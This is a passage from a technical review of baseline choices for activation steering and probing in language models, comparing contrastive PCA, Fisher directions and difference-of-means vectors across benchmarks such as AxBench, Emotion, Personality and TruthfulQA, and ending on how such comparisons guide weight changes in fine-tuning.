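A small share of task texts in the baseline can cancel the signal when the task moves the activations far from their usual place. With $\Delta=0$, the baseline variance reaches 9.5 only when 94% of the baseline texts are task texts. With $\Delta=9$, a 10% share raises it to 10.1, which is enough to cancel the signal.

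In their 2017 preprint, Abid and colleagues also advise choosing a baseline that has the structure the analyst wants to remove. They suggest a control group as the baseline for patients, measurements before a treatment for measurements after it, and a uniform group for a mixed one. The uniform group can work because both groups contain the variation within a group, but only the mixed one contains the differences between groups. By the same logic, an analyst could use addition problems alone as the baseline for a mixture of addition and multiplication problems to find what separates the two.

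Work on language models uses at least five kinds of baseline, which have different gaps:

| Baseline | What it cancels | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|
| Generic text | The offset and variation common to ordinary text | Format, topic and style peculiar to the task texts |
| Neutral text | Topic or form, where it matches the task texts | Habits of writing that come with the concept |
| Other concepts | Variation found across the whole collection | Confounds that only the target's examples have |
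| Opposite class | Whatever the two classes share | Every other difference between the classes |
| Same prompts in the base model | Differences in content that both models represent alike | Every change that later training made |

### Generic text

The simplest choice is a sample of ordinary text. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, wanted to steer a model using only a set of example texts, including for behaviours with no obvious opposite, such as writing fantasy. They modelled each activation from the examples as

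$$h_i=a_i f+b+e_i ,$$

where $f$ is the direction of the behaviour, $b$ is an offset common to all the model's activations, and $e_i$ is everything else. If the $e_i$ average to zero, the mean over many activations is close to $\bar a f+b$. The offset is large, so this mean is a poor steering vector. The mean over a sample of training text is close to $b$, and subtracting it leaves $\bar a f$.

Jorgensen and colleagues used GPT-2 XL's vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories to score the words in its vocabulary. Without the subtraction, all three vectors had the same top five words: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With it, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "triumph".

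They also computed vectors meant to make GPT-J-6B perform six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, subtracting the generic mean raised average accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from two tasks, capitals and English–French translation, and at some layers there was no gain.

The assumption that the $e_i$ average to zero is reasonable for features that vary from one example to the next, but not for features that all the examples share. The fantasy examples are all stories, and most training text is not, so the resulting vector probably contains some storytelling as well as fantasy. Using the other genres as the baseline would cancel the storytelling part. A covariance matrix computed from generic text has the same problem, and in the three-direction example it would often resemble the unrelated baseline.

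### Neutral text

Neutral text is closer to the task texts but leaves out the concept. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied this idea to Google's Gemma-2-27B, following a procedure that Sofroniew and colleagues used on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude wrote the task set of 205,200 short stories, which covered 171 emotions on the same 100 topics. Each emotion's vector was the average activation on its stories minus the average over all emotions.

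For the baseline, Hollowell collected activations on 500 emotionally neutral dialogues, five for each of the 100 topics. Hollowell then found the leading principal components that together explained 50% of the variance in these activations and projected them out of every emotion vector. This removed 18% of the vectors' variance.

That figure is hard to interpret. Every emotion had stories on every topic, so differences in topic had mostly cancelled out before the projection. The 18% may reflect some other confound, but it may also include emotion, since even neutral dialogues can differ in how pleasant their subjects are.

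Unlike subtraction, projection ignores how much the task varies along the directions it removes. In the three-direction example, formatting accounts for over 90% of the variance in all three baselines, so the 50% rule removes only formatting each time. The task signal then comes first even with the contaminated and unrelated baselines. But projection could entirely remove a direction with a task variance of 1,000 and a baseline variance of 100 if no other baseline direction varied as much, whereas contrastive PCA at $\alpha=1$ would give that direction a score of 900. And if a massive activation accounts for more than half of the baseline variance, the 50% rule removes only that component and leaves topic and style in place.

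After the projection, at least 52% of Hollowell's vectors still had their highest readings on tokens with no conceptual content. In documents that contained the name of the emotion, the highest reading fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. This could mean that confounds remain in the vectors, or that the model collects information about a passage's mood at punctuation marks and other neutral tokens, as earlier work on sentiment found.

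van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used the same 50% rule with 40 neutral stories, which match the emotional texts in form more closely than dialogues do. They studied two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and had each of them write a set of stories. They then ran both models on both sets and compared the principal components of the emotion vectors with human ratings.

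The first component tracked valence (how pleasant an emotion is) in every combination, with peak correlations between 0.72 and 0.83. The second component's correlation with arousal (how agitated or calm an emotion is) depended on which model had written the stories, even though the procedure stayed the same. It reached 0.41 to 0.45 on Gemma's stories and at most 0.21 on Apertus's, whichever model processed them. The neutral stories apparently changed along with the emotional ones, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the baseline from that of the task texts.

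A researcher who knows the confound can build a baseline that contains little else. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) does this for answer format. The model judges the same input under different instructions, such as to answer "Yes" or "No", "True" or "False", or "A" or "B". The difference between the activations under two instructions mainly reflects the instructions themselves. The leading directions of the centred differences form the columns of a matrix $E$, and the method removes them from a probe $w$ by computing $(I-EE^\top)w$. It chooses how many directions to remove by checking which ones recur in two halves of the data, and the median is eight.

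We usually can't be sure that neutral text contains the confound, but this reference certainly does. However, it corrects only for the confounds the researcher thought to vary. It also assumes that the model's judgement stays the same under the different instructions. If the judgement changes, the differences include some of it, and the projection removes that too.

### Other concepts

Contrastive Covariance Steering uses the other concepts in a collection as its baseline. This works well if examples of those concepts vary in the same unwanted ways as examples of the target concept. Xenos and colleagues tested this by adding a confound to the data for ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark.

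The instructions were grouped into five topics and used to build two training sets of equal size. One set has the natural mixture of topics, and the other takes about 90% of its examples from a single topic. The score for the steered text runs from 0 to 2 and combines ratings for the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency.

| Steering vector | Score with skewed topics | Change from balanced topics | Cosine with the topic direction |
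|---|---|---|---|
| Target mean minus the mean of all class means | 0.306 | −46% (from 0.565) | 0.849 |
| The same, projected onto the contrastive subspace | 0.543 | −12% | 0.071 |
| The same, with the topic direction removed by hand | 0.583 | – | 0 |

A cosine of 0.849 means that 72% of the unprojected vector's squared length lay along the topic direction. The projection reduced this share to 0.5% without using topic labels. Removing the topic direction by hand brought the score to 0.583, slightly above the unprojected vector's score on balanced data. The skewed examples therefore contained enough information about the concept to match that score, but the topic had obscured it.

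The baseline in this test contains the confound, which is topic. The unprojected vector could lean so far towards the topic only because the other classes had a different mixture of topics on average. The projection can remove the topic because it also varies among those classes. If the target's examples had all come from one website with an unusual layout, and no other class had anything similar, the penalty for that layout would be close to zero and the projection could keep the confound.

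Xenos and colleagues also varied the number of reference concepts. They steered towards 20 target concepts, using 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 reference concepts from a separate pool of 470, and repeated each draw five times. Five to ten reference concepts brought most of the improvement. The average score was 0.811 with ten, peaked at 0.814 with 20, and was lower with 50.

Even with no reference concepts, the method in this sweep subtracted a class of texts without any concept. That leaves two classes, and with only two, any weight above 1 penalises the direction between their means. Part of the gain from adding the first few concepts may therefore come from avoiding this penalty, and only the rest from covering more confounds.

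Xenos and colleagues attribute the decline at 50 to noise or to reference concepts that resemble the target, which would act like the contaminated baseline. Dilution could also contribute, since the method averages over the reference classes. In the three-direction example, averaging the matched baseline with the unrelated one gives formatting a variance of 59 and the task signal a variance of 2. Their scores at $\alpha=1$ are then 41 and 8, so formatting comes first again, and the task signal overtakes it only when $\alpha$ exceeds about 1.6. Xenos and colleagues chose the weight separately for each concept, which would partly offset the dilution.

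### The opposite class and the matched tail

Many steering vectors come from comparing examples of a behaviour with examples of its opposite, and they also include any other average difference between the two sets. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists differences in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing.

The opposite class is also a risky baseline for comparing covariances. Positive and negative reviews each vary in how strong their sentiment is, so subtracting one covariance from the other can cancel the sentiment direction unless the analyst measures both sets around the mean of the negative reviews.

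In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared two baselines, the opposite class and a closer match. They wanted to capture the moment when a model is about to produce a behaviour. To steer towards dogs, for example, they gave the model an instruction to write about dogs, some examples, a new question, and the start of an answer that breaks off just before the dog would appear: "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The matched baseline was the same question and unfinished answer without the instruction and examples.

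They tested steering towards everyday things, styles and emotions, refusals, and nonsense. An output counted as a success if a judge model found that it showed the behaviour and was still readable. The table gives the success rates for three baselines:

| Model | Vector | No baseline | Negative examples | Matched tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Mean | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mean | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
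| Qwen2.5-7B | Mean | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |
| Gemma-2-9B | First principal component | 0.613 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | First principal component | 0.226 | 0.475 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | First principal component | 0.517 | 0.650 | 0.770 |

The matched tail was the best baseline in all six rows, and using it mattered more than how the vector was computed. In Gemma, the principal component was much better than the mean with no baseline (0.613 against 0.288), but with the matched tail the two differed by no more than 0.001.

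Ye and colleagues attribute this to how much the full prompt and its tail have in common. The average cosine similarity between their activations was 0.77 in Gemma, 0.82 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama. Some of that similarity probably comes from the offset common to all activations, which any baseline would cancel. Using the tail as the baseline also cancels the particular question and the half-finished sentence, which generic text would not.

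Each figure is the best over a grid of layers and steering strengths, so the absolute rates are probably too high, though this applies to all three baselines. A full prompt is also longer than its tail and has more turns of conversation, so the subtraction leaves those differences in the vector. They evidently did little harm to steering, but they might matter more in a probe, which can score well just by detecting that an instruction came earlier in the prompt.

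### The same prompts in the base model

A researcher can find out what training changed in a model by using the model before that training as the baseline. Lee and colleagues did this for safety training. At each layer, they subtracted 100 times the base model's covariance from the tuned model's. Their prompts were 500 harmful requests and 500 benign instructions with matching numbers of tokens.

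The tuned model and the base model process the same prompts, so differences between their activations cannot come from topic or wording. The comparison makes sense only because the tuned model started from the base model's weights, which gives them roughly the same coordinates. The coordinates of unrelated models would not correspond.

This baseline can still fail in both of the ways shown in the three-direction example. The base model may already separate harmful requests from benign ones along some direction, since they differ in subject matter. If the tuned model has about the same variance along that direction, subtraction cancels it, as with the contaminated baseline. Subtraction also leaves in every change that training made, including changes in tone or format. If tuning only made all activations 10% longer, every variance would rise by 21%, and contrastive PCA at $\alpha=1$ would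 return the base model's own first principal component. This particular problem disappears at $\alpha=100$.

Lee and colleagues first checked that the directions separate harmful from benign prompts on new data, by fitting them on half of the prompts and testing them on the other half. In the four main models, the harmful and benign averages were 2.7 to 3.2 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.97 to 0.99 if the readings are Gaussian. The directions are not just sampling noise, but the harmful and benign prompts came from different collections and may also differ in style.

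They then compared the top five contrastive directions with the harmful-minus-benign difference of means in eight models, using chat-formatted prompts. They measured the cosine of the angle between the difference of means and the subspace spanned by the five directions. It was between 0.95 and 0.99 in five models, 0.87 in SOLAR-10.7B, 0.76 in Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B and 0.23 in Starling-LM-7B. A random five-dimensional subspace in 4,096 dimensions would give a cosine of about 0.035.

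So the contrastive subspace usually contains most of the difference of means, but it is less clear that this results from the comparison with the base model. Half of the prompts were harmful and half benign, so the tuned model's covariance includes a quarter of the outer product of the difference of means with itself. When the two groups are many standard deviations apart, that term alone can put the direction among the leading components of plain PCA. The study doesn't report the overlap between the difference of means and the top five plain PCA components, which would show whether the comparison was needed to find the direction.

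It does compare single components with the difference of means in the four main models:

| Model | Best plain PCA component | Its cosine | Cosine of the first contrastive component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Third | 0.295 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | First | 0.333 | 0.26 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Ninth | 0.291 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | First | 0.636 | 0.33 |

Plain PCA has the higher figure in every row, but the comparison favours it because Lee and colleagues picked the best of several plain components and compared it with only the first contrastive one, averaged over layers. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, the five-dimensional subspace had an overlap of 0.99 at the layer with the clearest separation, while the first component had an average cosine of 0.10. These two figures are not directly comparable because the layers and prompt formats differed, but they suggest that the difference of means is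 mostly in the later contrastive components, which an analyst who kept only the first would miss.

Intervening on these directions changed how often some models refused harmful requests, but neither contrastive PCA nor plain PCA consistently found the direction with the largest effect.

### Choosing and checking a baseline

No baseline is best for every task, because the right one depends on the confounds in the task texts. The following steps turn that into something an analyst can check before trusting a direction:

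1. **Name the confounds.** Some vary from text to text, such as length, topic and layout. Others are constant across the task texts, such as the writer, the system prompt or the fact that all of them are stories. The constant ones are easier to overlook, and they affect the means more than the covariances.
2. **Check that the baseline contains them.** For a confound that varies, such as length, compute the difference of means between long and short task texts and measure the variance of both sets along it. A ratio near 1 is good, like formatting's 100/98 with the matched baseline. A ratio of 5, as with the unrelated baseline, means that most of the confound will remain. For a constant confound, make sure that the baseline texts share it.
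3. **Check that the baseline lacks the concept.** Read a sample of the baseline texts, or search them for the task. If the task's mean is far from the baseline's, even a few per cent of task texts are worth removing.
4. **Refit with a second baseline that has different gaps.** Compare the two subspaces by their principal angles. For emotions, one baseline could be neutral stories and the other could be stories about all the other emotions.

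If the direction stays the same in the last step, a confound could explain it only if both baselines lack that confound, so two baselines by the same writer or in the same format are a weak test. If the direction changes, one of the baselines either lacks a confound or contains the concept. In the three-direction example, the matched and unrelated baselines give perpendicular directions at $\alpha=1$. The disagreement alone doesn't show which direction is right, but reading the texts with the highest and lowest projections onto each one often does. In this example, those texts would differ in layout for one direction and in the task for the other.

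## Do these directions steer a model better than PCA or the difference of means?

The published results conflict. In October 2026, Xenos and colleagues reported that Contrastive Covariance Steering did better than PCA, the difference of means and four other steering methods on every benchmark they tried. In the same month, *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, by Razdan and Balamurugan, reported that Fisher directions and generalized eigenvectors almost never steered better than the difference of means.

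### Twelve benchmark settings

Xenos and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B in four domains:

- **AxBench** asks the model to answer ordinary instructions while steering pushes it towards one of 50 concepts, such as fishing or islands. The score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of a judge model's ratings for the concept, relevance and fluency, so it is zero if any of them is zero.
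- **Emotion** uses neutral writing tasks, such as a story about sorting laundry, and seven target emotions. The score is the strongest expression of the emotion (0–100) among the steering strengths that keep fluency and adherence to the task above 85.
- **Personality** applies the same rule to the Big Five traits.
- **TruthfulQA** multiplies the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative ones.

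Steering with a single vector had done badly on AxBench before. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 500 concepts and two Gemma models. The average steering score was 0.894 for prompting, 0.239 for the difference of means, 0.105 for the first principal component and 0.098 for a linear probe. The difference of means steered more than twice as well as the probe, although the two detected the concepts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.940.

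The table gives nine of the twelve settings from the 2026 comparison. The strongest baseline is the best of the six other steering methods.

| Setting | Unsteered | Difference of means | PCA | Strongest baseline | Contrastive Covariance Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench, Qwen | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.58 (Linear-AcT) | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| AxBench, Gemma | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.53 (PCA) | 0.84 | 1.03 |
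| Emotion, Llama | 16.5 | 58.6 | 64.7 | 64.7 (PCA) | about 78 | 74.3 |
| Emotion, Qwen | 19.7 | 61.9 | 63.1 | 63.1 (PCA) | 80.1 | 66.3 |
| Emotion, Gemma | 23.2 | 78.9 | 77.5 | 78.9 (difference of means) | 89.4 | 76.7 |
| Personality, Llama | 66.9 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 82.9 (Linear-AcT) | 83.1 | 75.2 |
| Personality, Qwen | 67.7 | 77.2 | 81.2 | 81.6 (Linear-AcT) | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Personality, Gemma | 60.7 | 77.2 | 72.7 | 77.2 (difference of means) | 82.4 | 70.4 |
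| TruthfulQA, Gemma | 79.5 | 84.8 | 85.7 | 85.7 (PCA) | 92.2 | 71.9 |

Contrastive Covariance Steering also had the highest scores among the steering methods in the other three settings, with 0.78 on AxBench in Llama, and 80.3 in Llama and 76.8 in Qwen on TruthfulQA. Its lead over the strongest baseline was 48–70% on AxBench and 13–27% on Emotion, but much smaller on Personality, where it was only 0.2 points in Llama.

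Contrastive Covariance Steering adds one vector at one layer. Linear-AcT, the closest competing method in several settings, rescales and shifts each coordinate at many layers. Prompting did better than Contrastive Covariance Steering on AxBench in all three models, but worse in the other three domains.

PCA beat the difference of means in seven of the nine settings, although it scored less than half as high in the original AxBench results. Xenos and colleagues used up to 32 principal components and tuned the number for each concept, while the original benchmark used only the first.

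The comparison also includes spectral editing of activations, an older covariance-based method that Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2024. It computes cross-covariances from positive and negative examples, keeps the directions aligned with the positive examples and discards those aligned with the negative. It hardly changed the models' behaviour here. Its Emotion scores were 17.7, 20.9 and 24.8, each within two points of the unsteered model, and it scored 0.23 and 0.24 on AxBench in Qwen and Gemma. This may be because it moves each activation towards a projected version of itself. A projection can remove unwanted content but can't add a concept that the activation lacks, and three of the four domains require the model to express something new.

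### How much comes from the covariance?

Contrastive Covariance Steering recentres the difference of means on the average of all the classes and then projects it. Only the projection uses covariances. Xenos and colleagues tested each step without the other on AxBench. Projection raised the score by 0.28 to 0.36 for the ordinary difference of means and by 0.17 to 0.19 for the recentred one.

The entries below are based on these gains and the scores for fixed and tuned settings. Some come from subtracting reported gains, so they are accurate only to about 0.02.

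| Steering vector on AxBench | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Displacement from the average of all classes | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| The same, projected with $k=32$ and $r=1$ | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Projected with $k=32$ and $r$ tuned | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Projected with $k$ and $r$ tuned | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Recentring alone accounts for at least half of the improvement over the difference of means, and it is enough to beat the strongest baseline in each model. This may be because Wu, Arora and colleagues built AxBench with examples from two sources. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples that contain a concept, and the model under test wrote those without one. If Xenos and colleagues kept this arrangement, every difference of means also contains the difference between the two models' writing. Recentring on the average over 50 concepts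 cancels nearly all of that difference without using a covariance.

With fixed values of $k$ and $r$, the projection barely improves on the recentred displacement in Llama and Qwen, and adds about 0.04 in Gemma. The rest of its benefit comes from tuning, mostly of the contrast weight $r$. Xenos and colleagues tuned both values for each concept by a vote over three folds of the evaluation prompts, so they apparently chose the settings on the same prompts they scored. If scores on single instructions have a standard deviation of 0.6, the average over AxBench's ten instructions per concept has a standard error of 0.19, as large as the whole gain from tuning. Picking the best of many settings could therefore produce part of that gain by chance.

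The results in the other domains depend less on tuning. The method beat all six baselines in 10 of the 12 settings with $k=32$ and $r=1$ everywhere, and in 11 with only $k$ fixed. The exceptions were all on Personality. On Emotion, the fixed values gave 77.2 in Qwen and 88.7 in Gemma, within three points of the tuned scores.

The TruthfulQA results are probably the best evidence that the projection itself helps. If truthful and untruthful answers are the only two classes, recentring doesn't change the direction of the vector, so any gain over the difference of means must come from the projection. The fixed version scored 89.3 in Gemma, compared with 84.8 for the difference of means, and 79.9 in Llama, compared with 51.8 without steering and 58.7 with prompting. Some of this gain may come from answers being more informative rather than more truthful. When asked who collects baby teeth from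 under a pillow, the unsteered Qwen model answered that it had no comment, which counts as true but uninformative, while the steered model answered that the tooth fairy is a myth.

The tuning selected $r=0$, which uses no baseline, for 5 of the 21 combinations of model and emotion but only 8 of 150 on AxBench.

### Human ratings, text quality and long conversations

A human study confirmed the judge model's ranking. Twenty-three people rated 296 AxBench responses for ten concepts without knowing which method had produced each response. Contrastive Covariance Steering scored 1.01 with both the people and the judge model. Linear-AcT came next, with scores of 0.50 and 0.66 respectively. Most responses had only one rater, and when two people rated the same response, their concept ratings matched only about 55% of the time. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking methods than for judging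 single responses.

Contrastive Covariance Steering's lead on AxBench shrinks as the required text quality rises. With no quality requirement, it raised the score by an average of 404% over the unsteered model, against 198% for Linear-AcT. When Xenos and colleagues required both fluency and relevance to reach 1.5 out of 2, the gains were 184% and 138%. At 1.6, its gain was 91%, against 87% for PCA, though only 11 concepts met that requirement for every method. Much of its advantage on AxBench therefore comes from expressing the concept strongly in text of moderate quality. On Emotion, however, it kept a clear lead at every threshold.

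Xenos and colleagues also tested whether steering holds up over conversations of 20 turns. They used Qwen3-8B, five concepts and 30 conversations per method. The table gives the percentage of replies that were at least minimally on-concept and at least somewhat fluent:

| Method | First three turns | Last three turns |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 93 | 80 |
| System prompt | 91 | 71 |
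| Linear-AcT | 52 | 37 |
| Difference of means | 36 | 10 |
| PCA | 9 | 4 |
| Spectral editing | 2 | 0 |

The difference of means failed mainly because the model began repeating itself, and its share of fluent replies dropped from 65% to 13%. With the system prompt, every reply was fluent, but the concept faded. The follow-up messages were not used in tuning, so the later turns are better evidence against a pure selection effect than the single-turn scores. The lead over the system prompt is less certain, because it is nine percentage points on 30 conversations and the prompt was a single sentence that a user could repeat or improve.

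### Fisher directions and generalized eigenvectors as steering vectors

Razdan and Balamurugan mainly studied conceptors, but they also tested the Fisher discriminant and generalized eigendecomposition in an appendix. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with seven traits: sycophancy, hallucination, evil, impoliteness, optimism, apathy and humour. For each trait, they used five pairs of opposed instructions and 20 questions to produce 100 activations with the trait and 100 with its opposite.

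They compared three directions for each trait. The first was the difference of means. The second was the Fisher direction, with oracle-approximating shrinkage of the within-class covariance. The third was the leading generalized eigenvector, with the covariance of the trait's activations in the numerator and the baseline covariance in the denominator. The baseline was the covariance of activations for all the other traits, plus a ridge of 0.01. They gave the Fisher and generalized directions the same sign and length as the difference of means.

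Here the aim was to suppress the trait. The score was

$$S=\frac{(b-t)\,a}{100},$$

where $b$ is the average trait rating without steering, $t$ is the rating with steering, and $a$ is the coherence of the steered text, all on a scale from 0 to 100. If steering lowers a trait from 60 to 30 and the coherence is 90, the score is 27. A negative score means that the trait became stronger.

The Fisher direction scored higher than the difference of means in 2 of 21 settings, and the generalized eigenvector did so in 1 of 14. In that one setting, apathy in Qwen2.5-7B, the generalized eigenvector scored −17.70 and the difference of means scored −20.04, but both scores were negative, meaning that both vectors made the model more apathetic.

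If the methods were equally good and the settings independent, two or fewer wins in 21 would happen about once in 9,000 trials. But the settings share models and questions, and a tie counts as a failure to improve. Ties are likely for a trait such as evil, which a safety-trained model may hardly show. The models also gave only one response per question, without random sampling. The instructions for rating coherence were contradictory because they excluded factual correctness but reserved the top rating for text without hallucinations. The experiment is good evidence against using these directions unmodified, but it doesn't measure how much worse they are.

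### A Fisher direction that helps with reasoning

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, also had success with Fisher directions, using them to correct mathematical reasoning while a model writes. Their method, DynaSteer, detects sentences where the model is uncertain. To label such a sentence for training, it generates several continuations and keeps the sentence only if all of them reach the right answer or none do. It then selects the attention heads whose activations best separate the two kinds of sentence, groups the examples into clusters, and computes a Fisher direction in each cluster. When the model writes an uncertain sentence early in a solution, DynaSteer discards it and regenerates it with steering.

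The method did better than the other prompting and steering methods in all 15 combinations of three models and five mathematics and coding benchmarks. In Qwen3-1.7B, Wang and colleagues replaced the Fisher direction with two alternatives:

| Direction | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC23 | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 82.87 | 74.80 | 47.50 | 67.68 | 54.50 |
| Difference of means | 81.50 | 72.60 | 42.50 | 65.85 | 52.91 |
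| Singular value decomposition | 81.88 | 73.20 | 42.50 | 66.46 | 53.17 |

The gains over the difference of means are all positive but small. The largest is five percentage points on AMC23, or two of its 40 problems.

This doesn't show that the Fisher direction is a better way to push activations, because it has two functions in DynaSteer. The method reads each activation $h$ along the Fisher direction $w$ and sets the strength of the push to

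$$\eta(h)=\alpha\tanh\!\left(\max\!\left(0,\frac{m_+-w^\top h}{s_+}\right)\right),$$

where $m_+$ and $s_+$ are the mean and standard deviation of the readings for correct reasoning, and $\alpha$ here is the maximum strength. Activations that already look correct get no push. Replacing the Fisher direction therefore also replaces the detector that decides how hard to steer. With the difference of means as the detector, correct reasoning received 39% as much intervention as faulty reasoning. The Fisher direction reduced this share, as one would expect from a good filter. Better detection alone could explain the higher accuracy.

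### What could reconcile the results

The first possible explanation is the difference between a filter and a pattern. Contrastive Covariance Steering removes some components from a mean displacement and adds what remains, so the vector still points toward the target's activations. Razdan and Balamurugan added the Fisher direction and the generalized eigenvector themselves, which are filters, and Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe need not be the best steering direction.

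Adding an eigenvector does not by itself make steering fail. In 36 of the 150 AxBench fits, Xenos and colleagues ended up with $k=1$. Projecting a displacement onto a single direction leaves only that direction, so the method added the leading eigenvector of the contrastive matrix there. But that eigenvector comes from subtraction, so it maximises a difference of variances among vectors of equal length. In the earlier example with correlated coordinates, subtraction gave $(1,0)$ and division gave $(4,-3)$. Adding $(4,-3)$ also lowers the second coordinate, although the two coordinates normally rise and fall together.

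Another result by Razdan and Balamurugan suggests that this explanation is incomplete. They also projected a ten-dimensional subspace shared among the traits out of the difference of means. This is closer to what Contrastive Covariance Steering does, but it gave no consistent improvement either. The shared subspace may have contained part of the traits, since it was not built to preserve the target.

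The two studies also measured spread differently. Xenos and colleagues used scatter about a common mean, while Razdan and Balamurugan used covariances, which leave out any shift of the mean, to compute the generalized eigenvector. Their activations for a trait all came from a model instructed to show it. Much of the variation among those activations may therefore reflect the 20 questions and five instructions rather than the trait.

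The baseline was also small, with about 600 activations for the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B, so its measured variance was zero in most directions. In those directions, the ratio was the trait's variance divided by the ridge. The ridge of 0.01 had a different effect in each model. The reported conceptor eigenvalues imply that the largest variance for a trait was between 0.4 and 0.8 at layer 10 of the Llama model, but between 13 and 38 at layer 9 of Qwen2.5-7B. If the variances were similar at the layers used for steering, the ridge did little in the Qwen model to stop low-variance directions from ranking first.

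The Fisher direction probably had too little shrinkage for steering. If the variance was spread as widely as it would be across 20 directions with equal variance, the formula gives about 10% shrinkage for 200 activations. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, steering worked best with ridges equivalent to at least 91% shrinkage.

Finally, the tasks and the tuning differed. Xenos and colleagues mostly made models express things they otherwise wouldn't have, and chose the best of 11 steering strengths. Razdan and Balamurugan suppressed traits and scaled every vector to the length of the difference of means. A method could be good at introducing a concept but no better than the difference of means at removing one.

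### An experiment that would decide

These explanations make different predictions, so an experiment could separate them by using the same models, traits and activations throughout and changing one thing at a time:

| Possible explanation | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The generalized eigenvector is a filter | Multiply it by the regularised baseline covariance and steer with the resulting pattern | The pattern steers much better than the eigenvector |
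| Covariances leave out the shift of the mean | Use scatter about a common mean instead | The leading generalized eigenvector improves |
| There is too little data or too small a ridge | Collect thousands of responses per trait, or increase the ridge | Both tested directions improve |
| Suppression differs from expression | Use Contrastive Covariance Steering to suppress the same traits | Its lead over the difference of means disappears |
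| Tuning produced much of the lead | Choose $k$, $r$ and the strength on separate prompts | The lead shrinks on new prompts |

The multiplication in the first row is the most direct test because it keeps the data and eigenvector the same and changes only whether the experimenter adds the filter or the pattern. The comparison should include the recentred displacement without projection, since that vector accounts for much of the gain on AxBench. It should also sample several responses per question and, as Sadeghi and Becker did, set each vector's strength so that all the vectors have the same side effect on neutral text.

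Razdan and Balamurugan's main experiment shows why it matters to change one component at a time. They removed the fitted matrix from a conceptor intervention and kept its centre and overall scale. This changed 285 of 480 responses, but it did not clearly change how strongly the model showed the trait in any of the 12 settings. If they had compared the intervention only with the unsteered model, they would have attributed any effect of the centre and scale to the matrix.

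Multiplying the Fisher direction by the covariance would only return the difference of means. DynaSteer uses the Fisher direction both to read activations and to push them, so a more useful test would read with the Fisher direction but push along the difference of means. If this works as well as the full method, the benefit comes from detection. If accuracy falls to the level of the difference of means alone, the Fisher direction is also the better direction to push along for this task.

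## Can the comparison show which parts of a model's weights to change?

Unlike steering, which changes only a model's activations, fine-tuning changes its weights, and it often damages abilities unrelated to the new task. To limit this damage, several methods from 2025 and 2026 compare activations on the task with activations on text where the model's behaviour should stay the same. They select directions within each weight matrix, rather than whole layers or individual weights.

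### From activations to weight changes

A linear layer multiplies its input activation $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If training changes $W$ to $W+\Delta W$, the layer's output changes by $\Delta W x$. The average squared size of this change over a dataset is

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\Delta W x\rVert^2=\operatorname{tr}\big(\Delta W\,M\,\Delta W^\top\big),\qquad M=\mathbb E\,[xx^\top].$$

$M$ is the uncentred second-moment matrix, or the scatter about zero. Along a unit vector $v$, the quantity $v^\top M v$ equals the variance plus the squared mean, and it is often called the energy.

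As with ROME, the covariance would be wrong here because it leaves out the mean. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) also makes this point. Suppose the activations have variance 1 and mean 10 along $v$, and a weight change adds the projection $v^\top x$ to one output coordinate. That coordinate changes by about 10 at every token. The mean square of the change is 101, but the covariance would give 1.

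The simplest weight change is $\Delta W=uv^\top$, which takes the dot product of the input with $v$ and adds that multiple of $u$ to the output. Its average squared effect is $\lVert u\rVert^2\,v^\top M v$, where $M$ is the second-moment matrix of the inputs. Dividing the effect on the task by the effect on the baseline cancels $\lVert u\rVert^2$ and leaves the ratio that generalized eigendecomposition maximises.

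The table applies this to the three-direction example, with the variances as energies. It scales each change so that its mean squared effect on the task is 10:

| Direction read | Task energy | Baseline energy | $\lVert u\rVert^2$ needed | Effect on the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared formatting | 100 | 98 | 0.1 | 9.8 |
| Task signal | 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Nearly silent direction | 0.05 | 0.001 | 200 | 0.2 |

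The nearly silent direction has the smallest side effect, so choosing a faint direction for its high ratio is less clearly a mistake here than it was for finding a concept. But the weight change it needs is 14 times as long as the one for the task signal, and could do a lot of harm on texts that the baseline didn't cover. Subtraction compares changes of equal size, so at moderate contrast weights it ranks directions higher when a small change along them has a large effect.

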